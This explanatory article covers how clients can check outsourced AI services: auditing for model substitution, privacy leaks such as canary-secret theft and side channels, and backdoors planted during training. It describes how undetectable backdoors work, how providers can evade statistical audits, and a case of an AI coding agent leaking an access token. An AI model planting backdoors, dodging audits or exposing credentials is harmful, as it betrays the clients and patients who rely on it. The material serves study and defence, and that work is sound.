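A hospital may not soon notice from patients' results that a provider has switched to a worse model. Suppose that 60 of the women a hospital screens each year have breast cancer, and that the agreed model catches 80% of cancers, or 48 a year on average. The provider secretly replaces it with a cheaper model that catches 74%, or about 44.

Even with the agreed model, the number caught varies by chance from year to year. The standard error, the typical size of this variation, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 60), or about 5.2 percentage points. The fall of six points is only about 1.2 standard errors. An honest provider would catch 44 or fewer in about one year out of eight, so a hospital that complained after one bad year would have a weak case.

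The hospital would need results for about 290 cancers to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% risk of accusing an honest provider. Collecting them would take nearly five years, during which the cheaper model would miss about 18 cancers that the agreed one would have caught. The hospital would also have to wait for the missed cancers to come to light, which can take until the woman's next screening. The Swedish trial measured a difference of about this size, but it had more than 100,000 women. A provider that served 50 hospitals like this one would see 290 cancers in about five weeks, but the provider is the party the hospital wants to check.

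### How a black-box test works

A faster approach is to compare the provider's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. This is a black-box test because the auditor sees only the inputs and outputs. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces one for language models with public weights.

1. The auditor chooses some prompts, such as 25 scraps of Wikipedia text for the model to continue.
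2. The auditor sends each prompt to the service about ten times, and also runs a trusted copy of the model about ten times on each prompt.
3. For pairs of answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which both have the same character. Let A be the average count when both answers come from the service, B when both come from the trusted copy, and C when there is one of each. The test statistic is D = A + B − 2C.
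4. The auditor works out how large D could get by chance. One way is to pool all the answers, shuffle them into two random groups, recalculate D, and repeat this many times. If the real D is larger than 99% of the shuffled ones, the service fails.

If the service runs the same model as the auditor, mixed pairs match about as often as pairs from a single source, and D is close to zero. For example, if A, B and C are all 12, D is 0. If A is 14, B is 12 and C is 9, D is 8, because answers from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other source.

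In simulations with lower-precision weights and hidden watermarks, this test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4%. It detected every switch to a different model, except between Llama models, where it detected about three quarters.

Gao and colleagues then tried the test on companies that were selling access to four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Of 31 endpoints (one model as sold by one company), 11 failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test they took, and one was about as far from the published Llama model as an entirely different model would have been. But its answers were also less varied than they should have been, which could simply mean that Perplexity ignored the requested setting for randomness. Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could affect the answers. One was Together, which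 said that it used quantisation and still passed every test. (Liang is a co-founder of Together, as the paper discloses.)

These results are more than two years old and cover well-known companies selling models that anyone can download. The most striking recent evidence concerns much less reputable sellers.

### Resellers of restricted models

OpenAI, Google and other developers don't sell access to their models in every country, and some researchers can't afford the official prices, so unofficial resellers sell access instead. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services "shadow APIs". An API is the interface through which one program calls another. The paper identified 17 such services, whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the services.

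The audit covered eight models from each of three resellers, 24 endpoints in all. To identify the model behind an endpoint, the auditors used fingerprinting, which means sending a fixed set of questions and finding the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Chance alone can't explain this, because in tests on endpoints the auditors had set up themselves, the method wrongly flagged correctly labeled endpoints only 3% of the time. At that rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than one endpoint in 24 on average.

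Of the eleven, four matched small open models, as one would expect from a reseller trying to save money. Three matched a different DeepSeek model from the one advertised. The other four matched a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. These may be routing mistakes, or the fingerprinting may be less reliable in practice than in the auditors' own trial, which included only three kinds of substitution. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test, where a model that small should have done far worse. The fingerprint may have been wrong, or the resellers may have used the small model for only some of the requests.

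The auditors also gave the endpoints medical and legal questions. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash correctly answered 83.82% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam through the official service, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. On a test of legal reasoning, the resellers' versions scored 40 to 43 points lower than the official one. The other two models tested on these questions lost much less accuracy.

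Oddly, all three Gemini-2.5-flash endpoints had passed the fingerprint test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers served the real model but switched off or shortened its step-by-step reasoning to save money. It would be surprising for that to affect multiple-choice answers so much, and answers cut off in the middle might also explain the result. Each reseller agreed with the official service on between 49.57% and 49.65% of the medical questions. They may all have been buying from the same faulty source, though the scores alone can't establish that. A customer who had checked only the model's identity would have found no problem, then received wrong answers to most medical questions.

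An ordinary benchmark can miss a substitution in the same way. Qwen2.5-7B, the small model that seemed to be standing in for GPT-4o-mini at one reseller, scored 42.93% on a set of hard science questions, against 44.61% for GPT-4o-mini itself. The gap was wider on competition mathematics, at 3.33% against 14.44%. Higher prices didn't seem to bring better service, but the audit covered only 24 endpoints and could easily have missed a moderate effect of price.

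A hospital with a written contract and a known supplier is in a much better position than these customers. The shadow market mostly shows how sellers behave when they have no reputation to lose and their customers can't sue them.

### Failures without a cheat

A reputable provider can still return wrong answers by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains how three software bugs degraded the answers of its Claude models in August and September 2025.

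The earliest problem began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work among its servers greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. The system also tended to keep a user on the same server, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

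Another bug occasionally made the models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The last bug involved rounding. Parts of the system computed next-token probabilities at different precisions, so the most likely token could differ between them, and the system sometimes dropped the best token. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024 and removed it in August because its engineers believed they had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper fault in the code that searches for the most likely tokens. Rounding differences are harmless in most honest runs, but they can occasionally cause serious errors.

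Anthropic's tests missed all this for weeks, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited its engineers' access to users' conversations, which made the faulty answers harder to find. Anthropic says it never lowers the quality of its models to cope with demand, but its customers had no way to check that. From the outside, a bug that sends some requests to the wrong servers looks much like a deliberate attempt to save money.

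Wrong answers can also come from sabotage by another customer of the same cloud company. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed that one user of a shared graphics processor could change a single bit in the memory holding another user's model. In their demonstration, this cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. A published hash of the weights would not reveal the change, because it affects only the copy in memory and not the file on disk.

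The danger is limited for now. Lin and colleagues produced the effect on one type of Nvidia card and found no sign of it on two others. Error-correcting memory repairs the single-bit changes they observed but slows the model by up to 10%, and Nvidia recommends switching it on. A drop in accuracy to 0.1% would also be obvious within minutes. A slight drop would be more dangerous, because the hospital would again have to count cancers to detect it.

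### How a cheat can pass

A provider that replaces a tenth of its answers saves less money than one that replaces them all, but it is much harder to catch with a statistical test because the rest of its answers are genuine.

Legitimate differences between companies make substitution harder to detect. Companies that host the same public model use different randomness settings, repetition penalties and standing instructions, often without documenting them. Tests must allow for these differences to avoid flagging honest companies, but they may then miss dishonest ones. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) adjusted two earlier tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, to tolerate a range of legitimate settings. Neither adjusted test ever detected the substitution when a tenth of 200 short answers came from a substitute model.

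Their own method feeds each answer into a trusted copy of the advertised model and measures how improbable that model finds it. Honest settings tend to make the whole batch of answers slightly more or less improbable, so the method first corrects for this shift. It then counts the answers that are still very improbable, because a substitute model leaves a few of these. With 200 requests, 10% of them answered by a substitute, the method caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and setting. In one combination, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform, and the method caught it at most 7% of the time on long answers, even when a quarter of the answers were fake.

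Mei and colleagues also ran the method on 26 endpoints that they had classed as honest based on the providers' documentation and a short probe. For each endpoint, at most 6.9% of audits raised an alarm. This is mildly reassuring about the ordinary market, since an endpoint that replaced a tenth of its answers with those of an unrelated model would almost certainly have stood out.

The method still misses substitutions that affect a small enough share of answers. For long answers from one of the models, it raises an alarm only if more than five answers out of 200 are very improbable. A provider that replaces 1% of answers changes about two in 200, so it will nearly always pass. Anthropic's routing bug would also have passed in the weeks when it affected 0.8% of requests. An auditor can send more requests, but the number needed rises steeply as the share of replaced answers falls.

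A provider can also cheat by recognising the test, just as a host can with a hospital's test images. Sending the same odd scrap of Wikipedia ten times doesn't look like a customer's normal work. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test designed to be harder to recognise. It sends each ordinary-looking prompt to the service once, gets many answers to the same prompt from a trusted copy of the model, and finds where the service's answer ranks among them on a numerical score. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should spread out evenly over many prompts. However, this was the other test that missed every 10% substitution in the comparison by Mei and colleagues.

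*KBF* (2026) reports better figures for a test of which facts near the edge of its knowledge a model can recall. The test caught all 155 substitutions tried and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine endpoints. However, 16 checks are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low, because a test with a rate of 17% would still raise no false alarms in 16 checks about one time in twenty. The test also needs access to an official service for comparison, so it can expose a dishonest reseller but not a dishonest developer.

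The hospital with the mammograms has the same difficulty, because the provider keeps its model secret and there is no trusted copy. The hospital can keep a set of old exams with their scores, mix them in with new patients' exams from time to time, and see whether the scores have changed. This is a good way to catch an accidental update, and it needs no statistics if the model always gives the same image the same score. It won't catch a provider that stores its old answers and returns them when the same image is sent again, or one that was running the wrong model from the start. To rule those out, the hospital needs evidence that only the provider can supply, such as a cryptographic proof that the committed model produced the score.

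## Privacy: what the provider and others can learn

Checking the scores can't stop a provider's employee from copying the images, so a hospital that wants to prevent this needs a scheme that limits what the provider learns.

### The definitions

A scheme has *input privacy* if the party that runs the computation learns nothing about the client's input. Cryptographers make "nothing" exact with a guessing game, an idea that Goldwasser and Micali introduced for encryption in the early 1980s. The server chooses two mammograms of the same size. The hospital tosses a coin to decide which one to send through the scheme, and the server tries to guess which it was. The scheme has input privacy if, for every pair of images and every server S*,

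Pr[S* guesses correctly] < 1/2 + ε

Here S* means the same as in the definition of integrity, and ε is negligibly small, so the server does almost no better than guessing at random. Letting the server choose the images makes the test strict. A scheme that hid everything except whether the patient had breast implants would fail, because the server could choose one image with implants and one without. The images must be the same size because encryption doesn't hide the length of a message, and eavesdroppers can exploit that. In an ordinary deployment, the provider's software decrypts the image, so the server would win the game every time.

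*Model privacy* has two forms, because either the operator of the machines or the client might want to steal the weights. Model privacy against the operator means the operator learns nothing about the weights loaded on its machines. A provider that rents hardware needs this, and so does a hospital that runs its own model on a rented machine. Model privacy against the client means the client learns nothing about the model beyond what the outputs reveal.

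A model's outputs can reveal a lot about it. Suppose a credit model multiplies ten facts about a borrower by ten weights and adds a constant. A client who sends eleven well-chosen applications gets eleven equations and can solve for the ten weights and the constant. Larger models are harder to copy, but Carlini and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models through the company's public interface for less than $20. A scheme could meet the definition and still let a client copy the credit model, so the model owner also has to limit the number of queries or round the answers.

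### Encryption, retention and training

Contracts and product pages offer several protections that sound like input privacy but are weaker.

| Protection | What it prevents | Who can still read the image |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption in transit | Reading on the network | Every company that decrypts the data along the way |
| Encryption at rest | Reading from a stolen disk | Anyone with the key, which usually includes the provider's software |
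| Zero data retention | Later reading of a stored copy | The provider, the operator and any intruder, while the model runs |
| No training on customers' data | The data influencing a future model | The provider, and anyone who gets into its storage |
| Input privacy | Any reading by the party that runs the computation | Only the client |

Zero data retention is a provider's promise not to store prompts or outputs after answering. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) defines it more loosely, as not routinely storing them after processing the request. Under either definition, the provider still reads the prompt, and the client usually cannot check whether the provider deletes it afterwards.

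A company that promises not to train on prompts can still keep them for years. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many companies that host models, has separate settings for training and retention. Switching off training there avoids providers that train on prompts but not providers that keep them. Under Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms, the company would keep new chats for up to five years if the user allowed training and normally for 30 days if not. *Who Reads Your Prompts*, from the newsletter meshintelligence, compares six services and covers retention, training and review for abuse separately. These policies can depend on which account a programmer logs in with.

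### Why a copied input leaves no trace

If a provider returns a wrong score, the hospital still has the image and the score as evidence. Because the provider has committed to a model, an auditor with access to that model can recompute the score months later. If the provider falsified 1% of a year's 15,000 scores, an auditor who recomputed 500 of them, chosen at random, would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one false score.

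The same audit would not detect copying. A provider returns the correct score, F(x), whether or not it copies the image, so no calculation on any number of answers can show whether it did. The hospital can find out only from another source, such as a whistleblower, an inspection of the provider's machines, or the images turning up somewhere they shouldn't be.

Once the hospital learns that a score was false, it can correct the score and call the patient back, though this may come too late if her cancer has been growing for two years. But it cannot withdraw an image that somebody has already copied, and deleting one copy doesn't show that there are no others.

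This weakens the protection of a contract. Suppose an employee could sell a set of images for $10,000 and the penalty is $1 million. A purely self-interested employee would hold back only if the chance of getting caught was above 1%. The hospital can raise that chance for false scores by checking more of them, but it mostly can't do so for copied images. It therefore has to prevent copying by keeping the data in the building, sending less of it, or using a method of computation that never gives the provider a readable image.

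### Two million planted secrets

Copying does become visible if the thief uses the stolen data. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes an experiment that relied on this. Between July and November 2026, a team led by HD Moore, chief research officer of the US industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained secrets that existed nowhere else, such as a web link, a password, or a key to an account on Amazon's cloud, AWS. The keys worked, but the accounts were empty and logged every attempt to use the keys. Security researchers call such bait a canary.

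Faisal (2026) explains in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* that each fake secret went into one prompt to one provider. When somebody used a secret, Dragos could look up the request that contained it, including the model, the route and the privacy setting.

The team found that attackers had broken into at least three companies that host models, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft was in mid-July. In the largest breach, the attackers copied every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. Those requests contained about 200 AWS keys. The attackers tried some of the keys within hours, searched the accounts for more credentials and tried to add their own users (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). One key that Dragos sent on 21 October was still in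 use three weeks later. The providers were also handling real customers' requests at the time, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attackers were copying requests as they entered the provider's system. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* notes that this is an interpretation and not a confirmed cause. If the inference is right, no retention setting could have protected those requests, because they were stolen before any such setting took effect.

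In the other two breaches, the stolen requests included some that Dragos had marked for zero retention. It is harder to tell what went wrong in these cases. The providers may have stored prompts they had promised not to store, or the attackers may have read the prompts as they passed through. When Moore writes, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," he seems to mean the second explanation.

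Other leaks needed no break-in. On one marketplace for AI services, sellers offered models at the lowest prices, turned on request logging and collected whatever customers sent. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes one seller, on a Mac in France, who took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in with them by hand. He also tried several AWS keys, one of which Dragos had sent through a different service. That service had been forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling its customers, and has since told Dragos that it stopped.

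Customers of such services often can't know who handles their requests. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes by sending requests with links to images on its own servers, which recorded the address of every system that fetched an image. It also sent slightly malformed requests, whose error messages identified companies further along the route. Several hundred of the routes included a system that Dragos could not identify. Network encryption doesn't hide the prompt from the companies on the route, because each one decrypts it to decide where to send it next. A zero-retention setting binds only the company that receives the request from the customer. Dragos also found that one seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, which is a breach of integrity.

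The last group of findings concerns a Chinese AI developer whose systems opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. The same thing happened when Dragos used the models through US resellers. Dragos did not name the developer in its report but later identified it as MiniMax, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), which cites Reuters.

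### How the companies responded

On 22 November OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers and notified all customers who might be affected. It also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) states that the research showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company is adapting the canary method for regular use, checking whether providers forward requests to others, and asking for validation before it restores an endpoint's status. As of 1 December it had not named the three providers. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether they are the three that the attackers broke into.

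MiniMax replied on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in a log and automatically opened some of them. It confirmed that the affected requests included zero-retention requests. The company has deleted the links and switched off the mechanism on the routes it has checked. Apart from the opened links, it found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

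This doesn't account for everything that Dragos observed. Twenty-four days after the model answered one prompt, somebody posted a secret link from it in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the link's first eight characters, so the person who posted it must have had a stored copy. The Hacker News reports that this was a copy of the full prompt, but a log of links like the one MiniMax describes would have been enough. According to The News International, MiniMax did not comment on the chat, or on later attempts to download private code that the prompts had mentioned.

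Three hosting companies have published notices about incidents of their own, which Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, summarises. (A public notice does not mean that OpenRouter removed the company.) They describe three quite different failures:

- At Together, an AI coding agent accidentally published an access token while working on public code. Outsiders used it to download stored samples of prompts, mostly from four days in June and July, and searched them for credentials.
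- At Phala, which sells inference on trusted hardware, an attacker took over a server that lacked the full protections and could read requests to one model while it processed them. This lasted from 21 October to 8 November.
- At Novita, a routing error sent more requests to MiniMax's own service than customers had agreed to.

Zero retention would have prevented the first of these leaks if Together had applied it to those requests, because there would have been no samples to download. Zero retention could not have stopped the attacker at Phala from reading requests in memory. At Novita, the outcome depended on whether MiniMax kept a promise that a different company had made.

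### What planted secrets can't detect

A login with a planted key leaves little doubt, because nobody could guess a key of that length. An opened link is weaker evidence, because software that scans for dangerous websites opens links, and so does a model with a search tool. An opened link therefore shows that a system processed the text, but not that a person read it.

The absence of an alert is very weak evidence that the prompts stayed private. A thief could copy the prompts and never act on them, or recognise the bait and avoid it. A provider could also train a model on the prompts without opening any of the links. The method is therefore good at exposing dishonest or careless providers, but it cannot show that a provider is honest.

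It also works best for text that contains something a thief would use, such as a password. Mammograms don't, so a company that stole them to train a rival model would give no sign of it. With dictated notes, a hospital could invent a patient whose phone number and e-mail address it controls, and watch for anyone trying to contact her. FINOS's *Data Leakage Prevention and Detection*, part of a framework for financial firms, recommends planting markers of this kind in data sent to outside models. The hospital would still learn of a leak only after it had happened, and Dragos's results don't show how likely a leak is, because the team tested general AI services and not suppliers of medical software.

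### Courts, open databases and network traffic

Data can also reach outsiders through a court order. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted evidence for their copyright suit against it. The order covered chats that users had deleted themselves, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. It did not apply to customers with zero-retention agreements. The duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep the chats it had already saved. The publishers then asked for older records. In November the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the decision in January 2026.

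Zero retention worked in this case because a provider can't hand over what it never stored. For customers without it, the case showed that a court can override a provider's deletion policy. A hospital's lawyers should assume that any record a provider keeps may become evidence in a dispute unrelated to the hospital.

Data can also be exposed without a court order or a theft. Fadilpašić (October 2026) reported in *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* that a company reselling access to AI models had left its files, including records of chats, in an unprotected database on the open internet.

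An eavesdropper on the network can learn something about the topic of a user's question to a language model even when the encryption works. The model usually sends its answer a few words at a time, as it writes them. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of each packet, and these patterns differ somewhat between topics. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft trained classifiers on these patterns to pick out questions about the legality of money laundering from thousands of unrelated questions, and tested them on 28 models.

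They then considered an observer who watches 10,000 ordinary conversations for each one on the chosen topic. With so few targets, false alarms could easily outnumber correct matches, as in intrusion detection. For many of the models, the classifier could be set to find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms in the test. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random amounts of padding to their answers, which makes the attack less accurate but doesn't eliminate it.

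A provider that returns one number per mammogram can largely prevent this attack by making every reply the same length. An observer would then learn only how many exams the hospital sends and when. Services that stream long answers to doctors or bank staff are more vulnerable.

### What the answers reveal

A model's output may reveal part of its input, even if nobody reads the input itself. The classic example concerns warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose varies greatly between patients, partly because of two genes. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, studied a model that calculates the dose from a patient's genes and details such as age, height and weight. They showed that somebody who has the model and knows a patient's dose and those details can work backwards to infer her genes.

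The attacker tries each possible variant g of a gene, uses the model f to predict the dose for a patient with that variant, and compares the prediction with the real dose. He also takes into account how common each variant is:

Pr[g | dose, details] ∝ Pr[g] × Pr[dose | f(details, g)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40%, 45% and 15% of people have variants A, B and C, and that for a patient of this age and size the model predicts weekly doses of 40, 30 and 20 milligrams. Suppose also that real doses are normally distributed around the predictions, with a standard deviation of 6 milligrams. Learning that the patient takes 20 milligrams a week then raises the probability that she has variant C from 15% to 57%.

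On real patients, the attack was up to 22% more accurate than guessing from how common the variants are. It was only about 5% less accurate than models that Fredrikson and colleagues trained specifically to predict the genes. Most of this accuracy comes from the genes' effect on the dose rather than from a leak of the training data. Any accurate model will reflect that effect, so the attack also works on patients whose records the developer never saw. But it was about 4% more accurate for patients in the training data, so the model had also retained something about those individuals.

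Perfect input privacy would not prevent this attack. Even if the hospital calculates the dose through a scheme that reveals nothing to the server, the doctor still receives the dose and writes a prescription, which a pharmacist and an insurer read. Anyone who sees the dose, knows the patient's basic details and has the model can work backwards as before. The scheme can't alter the dose to stop them, because then it would return the wrong answer.

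The outputs can also expose people whose data the developer used for training. A *membership inference* attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. If a developer trained a model only on mammograms from women with breast cancer, finding out that a woman's mammogram was used reveals her diagnosis. In the strongest attacks, the attacker trains many imitation models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group behaves more like the real model on that record.

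Such attacks are fairly weak against large language models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested one of the best on models with up to a billion weights. In realistic settings, when given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the attack picked out the training text less than 70% of the time, while guessing would succeed 50% of the time. For many individual texts, its answer was also no more consistent than a coin toss across training runs that made different random choices. But large language models typically train on each text about once, among billions of words, so a small model that trains many times on one hospital's records is likely to retain more about each patient.

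The main defence is *differential privacy*, which adds random noise during training so that no single record can affect the model much. For two training sets D and D′ that differ in one patient's record, and any set S of possible models, the training procedure M must satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

If ε is 0.1, including a patient's record makes any particular result at most about 11% more likely. The noise also makes the model less accurate. In simulated clinical trials, Fredrikson and colleagues found that enough noise to stop their attack led to doses that raised patients' risk of strokes, bleeding and death. Their dataset was small, and noise reduces accuracy less when there is more data. Some accuracy is still lost, though, and a hospital that buys the model should ask how much.

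### A flag and an objection

Suppose a provider scans every prompt for misuse without any person reading it, then deletes the prompt and keeps only a flag, "suspicious" or "not suspicious". The provider has probably kept a promise of zero retention, but it has not provided input privacy. In the guessing game, the server could choose one prompt that triggers the flag and one that doesn't, then use the flag to guess correctly every time.

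One could relax the definition so that the provider may learn the flag and nothing else. That would be a reasonable bargain for many clients, although a single yes or no can still be damaging if the scanner looks for mentions of abortion or suicide. The harder part is to make sure that the scanner keeps only the flag. MiniMax's monitoring system also kept just a small part of each prompt, but the part it kept was the secret link. (Providers have good reasons to look for misuse, and the conflict between this and privacy comes up again later.)

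In the US, the health-privacy law HIPAA generally lets a hospital send a patient's mammogram to an outside company without her consent if the company helps with her care and signs an agreement to protect the data. If she objects, she can ask the hospital not to send it, but the hospital can usually refuse. If the company then decrypts the image, there is no input privacy, even though the hospital has broken no law. Her consent would change the ethics of the case, but there would still be no input privacy because the company would still see the image.

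The definition also protects the client's data from the provider, but the client here is the hospital, so the patient gets no protection from the hospital itself. Hiding her mammogram from the company would meet her objection if she was worried about strangers seeing it. But if she doesn't want a company to profit from her body, or a machine to influence her care, encryption wouldn't help, and the hospital would have to leave her mammogram out.

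## Outsourced training and hidden backdoors

When a client outsources training instead of inference, the provider sends back a model, and the client has no agreed model to compare it with. The client can test the model on examples whose answers it knows, but the trainer may have planted a backdoor that makes the model behave differently on inputs that only the trainer can produce.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated an early example of such a backdoor in *BadNets* (2017). They trained a network that read American road signs about as well as an ordinary one, except that it mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when a particular sticker was on it. Tests on photographs of ordinary signs would not have revealed the backdoor. Other researchers then developed methods to detect such backdoors, which attackers found ways to evade.

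### The bank's loan model

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a client could ever detect a backdoor planted by the company that trained its model. In their example, a bank pays a company called Snoogle to train a model that approves or rejects loans based on the customer's name, age, income and address, and the amount requested.

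The bank tests the delivered model on past applications it withheld from Snoogle, which measures the model's accuracy well. If the bank uses 10,000 applications and the model is right 90% of the time, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.3 percentage points.

But suppose the model also approves any application that contains a hidden pattern, which occurs by chance in one application in a billion. The odds that the bank's 10,000 test cases include one are about 1 in 100,000. But Snoogle can put the pattern into any application by changing a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the amount. It could then sell a "profile-cleaning" service to people the bank would otherwise reject.

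A bank could run ten billion variations through the model and would probably find the pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore looked for backdoors that no feasible amount of searching would reveal.

### What "undetectable" means

Their definition resembles the guessing game for input privacy. Training uses random numbers, so even an honest trainer could return many different models. Let h be a model from honest training and h̃ one from a trainer who plants a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test T that the bank could feasibly run,

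|Pr[T(h̃) raises an alarm] − Pr[T(h) raises an alarm]| < ε

where ε is again negligibly small. Any test that catches backdoored models then raises false alarms on honest ones almost as often.

How much the paper proves depends on what the bank can examine. If the bank can only send inputs and read the answers, a trainer can make a backdoored copy of any classifier so that nobody without a secret key can feasibly find an input on which the copy and the original differ. Even after catching a hundred doctored applications, the bank could not make a new one itself.

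The result is narrower when a bank receives the weights and can inspect them too. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a backdoor can remain undetected despite full inspection of the weights, the training data and the random numbers. Their proof covers only two simple kinds of model, those that use a method called random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. It is an open question whether the proof extends to modern image and language models, which have many layers.

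Good test results, including those from robustness tests, therefore can't rule out a backdoor. Suppose a bank had a feasible test to certify that no small change to an application could flip the model's decision. An honestly trained robust model would pass and a backdoored one would fail, so the test would also detect the backdoor, which contradicts the proof. Further training by the bank may not help either, because the backdoors that work in any model can survive it. These results show that a dishonest trainer could plant such a backdoor, but not that anyone has.

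### The cryptographic assumptions in 2026

The proofs use a reduction, which shows how to turn any feasible test for the backdoor into a fast solution to a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. If that problem turned out to be easy, the proofs would no longer guarantee that the backdoor is undetectable. AI systems found several new attacks on cryptography in 2026, so the hardness assumptions need to be re-examined.

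The backdoor that works in any model relies on digital signatures, which normally prove who wrote a message. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens one signature scheme, HAWK. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without saying which. But a dishonest trainer can choose any signature scheme that is still secure, and the two companies say that the US government's post-quantum standards, which include signatures, are unaffected.

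For random Fourier features, the backdoor's proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, examines a new attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure. The attack needs a large quantum computer, and against the current standards it would take vastly more computation than older attacks. A separate AI result, OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, has led to slightly faster attacks on structured lattices with ordinary computers. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG thinks some of Anthropic's other findings strengthen the case for them. The backdoor's proof relies on general, unstructured lattices, so the new attacks don't seem to affect it.

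The backdoor in single-layer networks relies on the difficulty of the planted clique problem, which is to find a hidden group of mutual acquaintances in a large random social network. None of these announcements mentions this problem, so the 2022 argument still appears to hold.

### Disabling a backdoor without finding it

A bank that can't tell whether its model has a backdoor may still be able to stop one from working. For example, it could run the model on several copies of each application, each with different random noise added, and take the most common answer, so that a few carefully chosen digits no longer change the decision. To choose the amount of noise, the bank must know roughly how large the trainer's changes to an application are. A trainer who expects the noise can make larger changes, and enough noise to hide those might make the model useless for honest applicants.

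Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found cases in which a client can provably remove a backdoor without detecting it or seeing the weights. Their techniques take inspiration from an older way of getting correct answers out of an unreliable program. Suppose the correct credit score f is a weighted sum of the numbers on an application x. The bank picks a random application r, asks the model to score x + r and r, and subtracts:

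f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x)

If the arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock, each of the two inputs is completely random on its own, so the model never receives the pattern hidden in x. A model that is wrong on 1% of random inputs would then give a wrong result at most 2% of the time, however the applicant altered the form.

This works only if the true answers have a suitable mathematical structure, which neither the bank nor the trainer can choose. A weighted sum may predict loan defaults fairly well, but few real tasks follow one exactly. Adding random numbers to a mammogram produces an image for which cancer risk is meaningless.

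### Verifying the training

The client can also verify how the trainer made the model. The 2022 paper explains that this check has to cover the random numbers used in training, because a trainer can plant the paper's inspection-proof backdoors by running the agreed method on the agreed data and tampering only with those numbers. The client could supply the random numbers itself, require a proof that the trainer drew them fairly, or have several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together. Verification also requires an agreed method. If the bank hires Snoogle for its expertise and lets it design the training, the bank has nothing to check the training against.

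In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing except that a statement is true, to the fine-tuning of language models. Their system, since renamed VeriLoRA, leaves the original weights fixed and trains only a small addition to each layer. They tested it on models with 3 to 13 billion weights, using one high-end graphics processor. For a single training step on a single example, the proof took 122 to 249 seconds, and the commitments needed for the proof took another 156 to 554 seconds. Checking the proof took less than four seconds.

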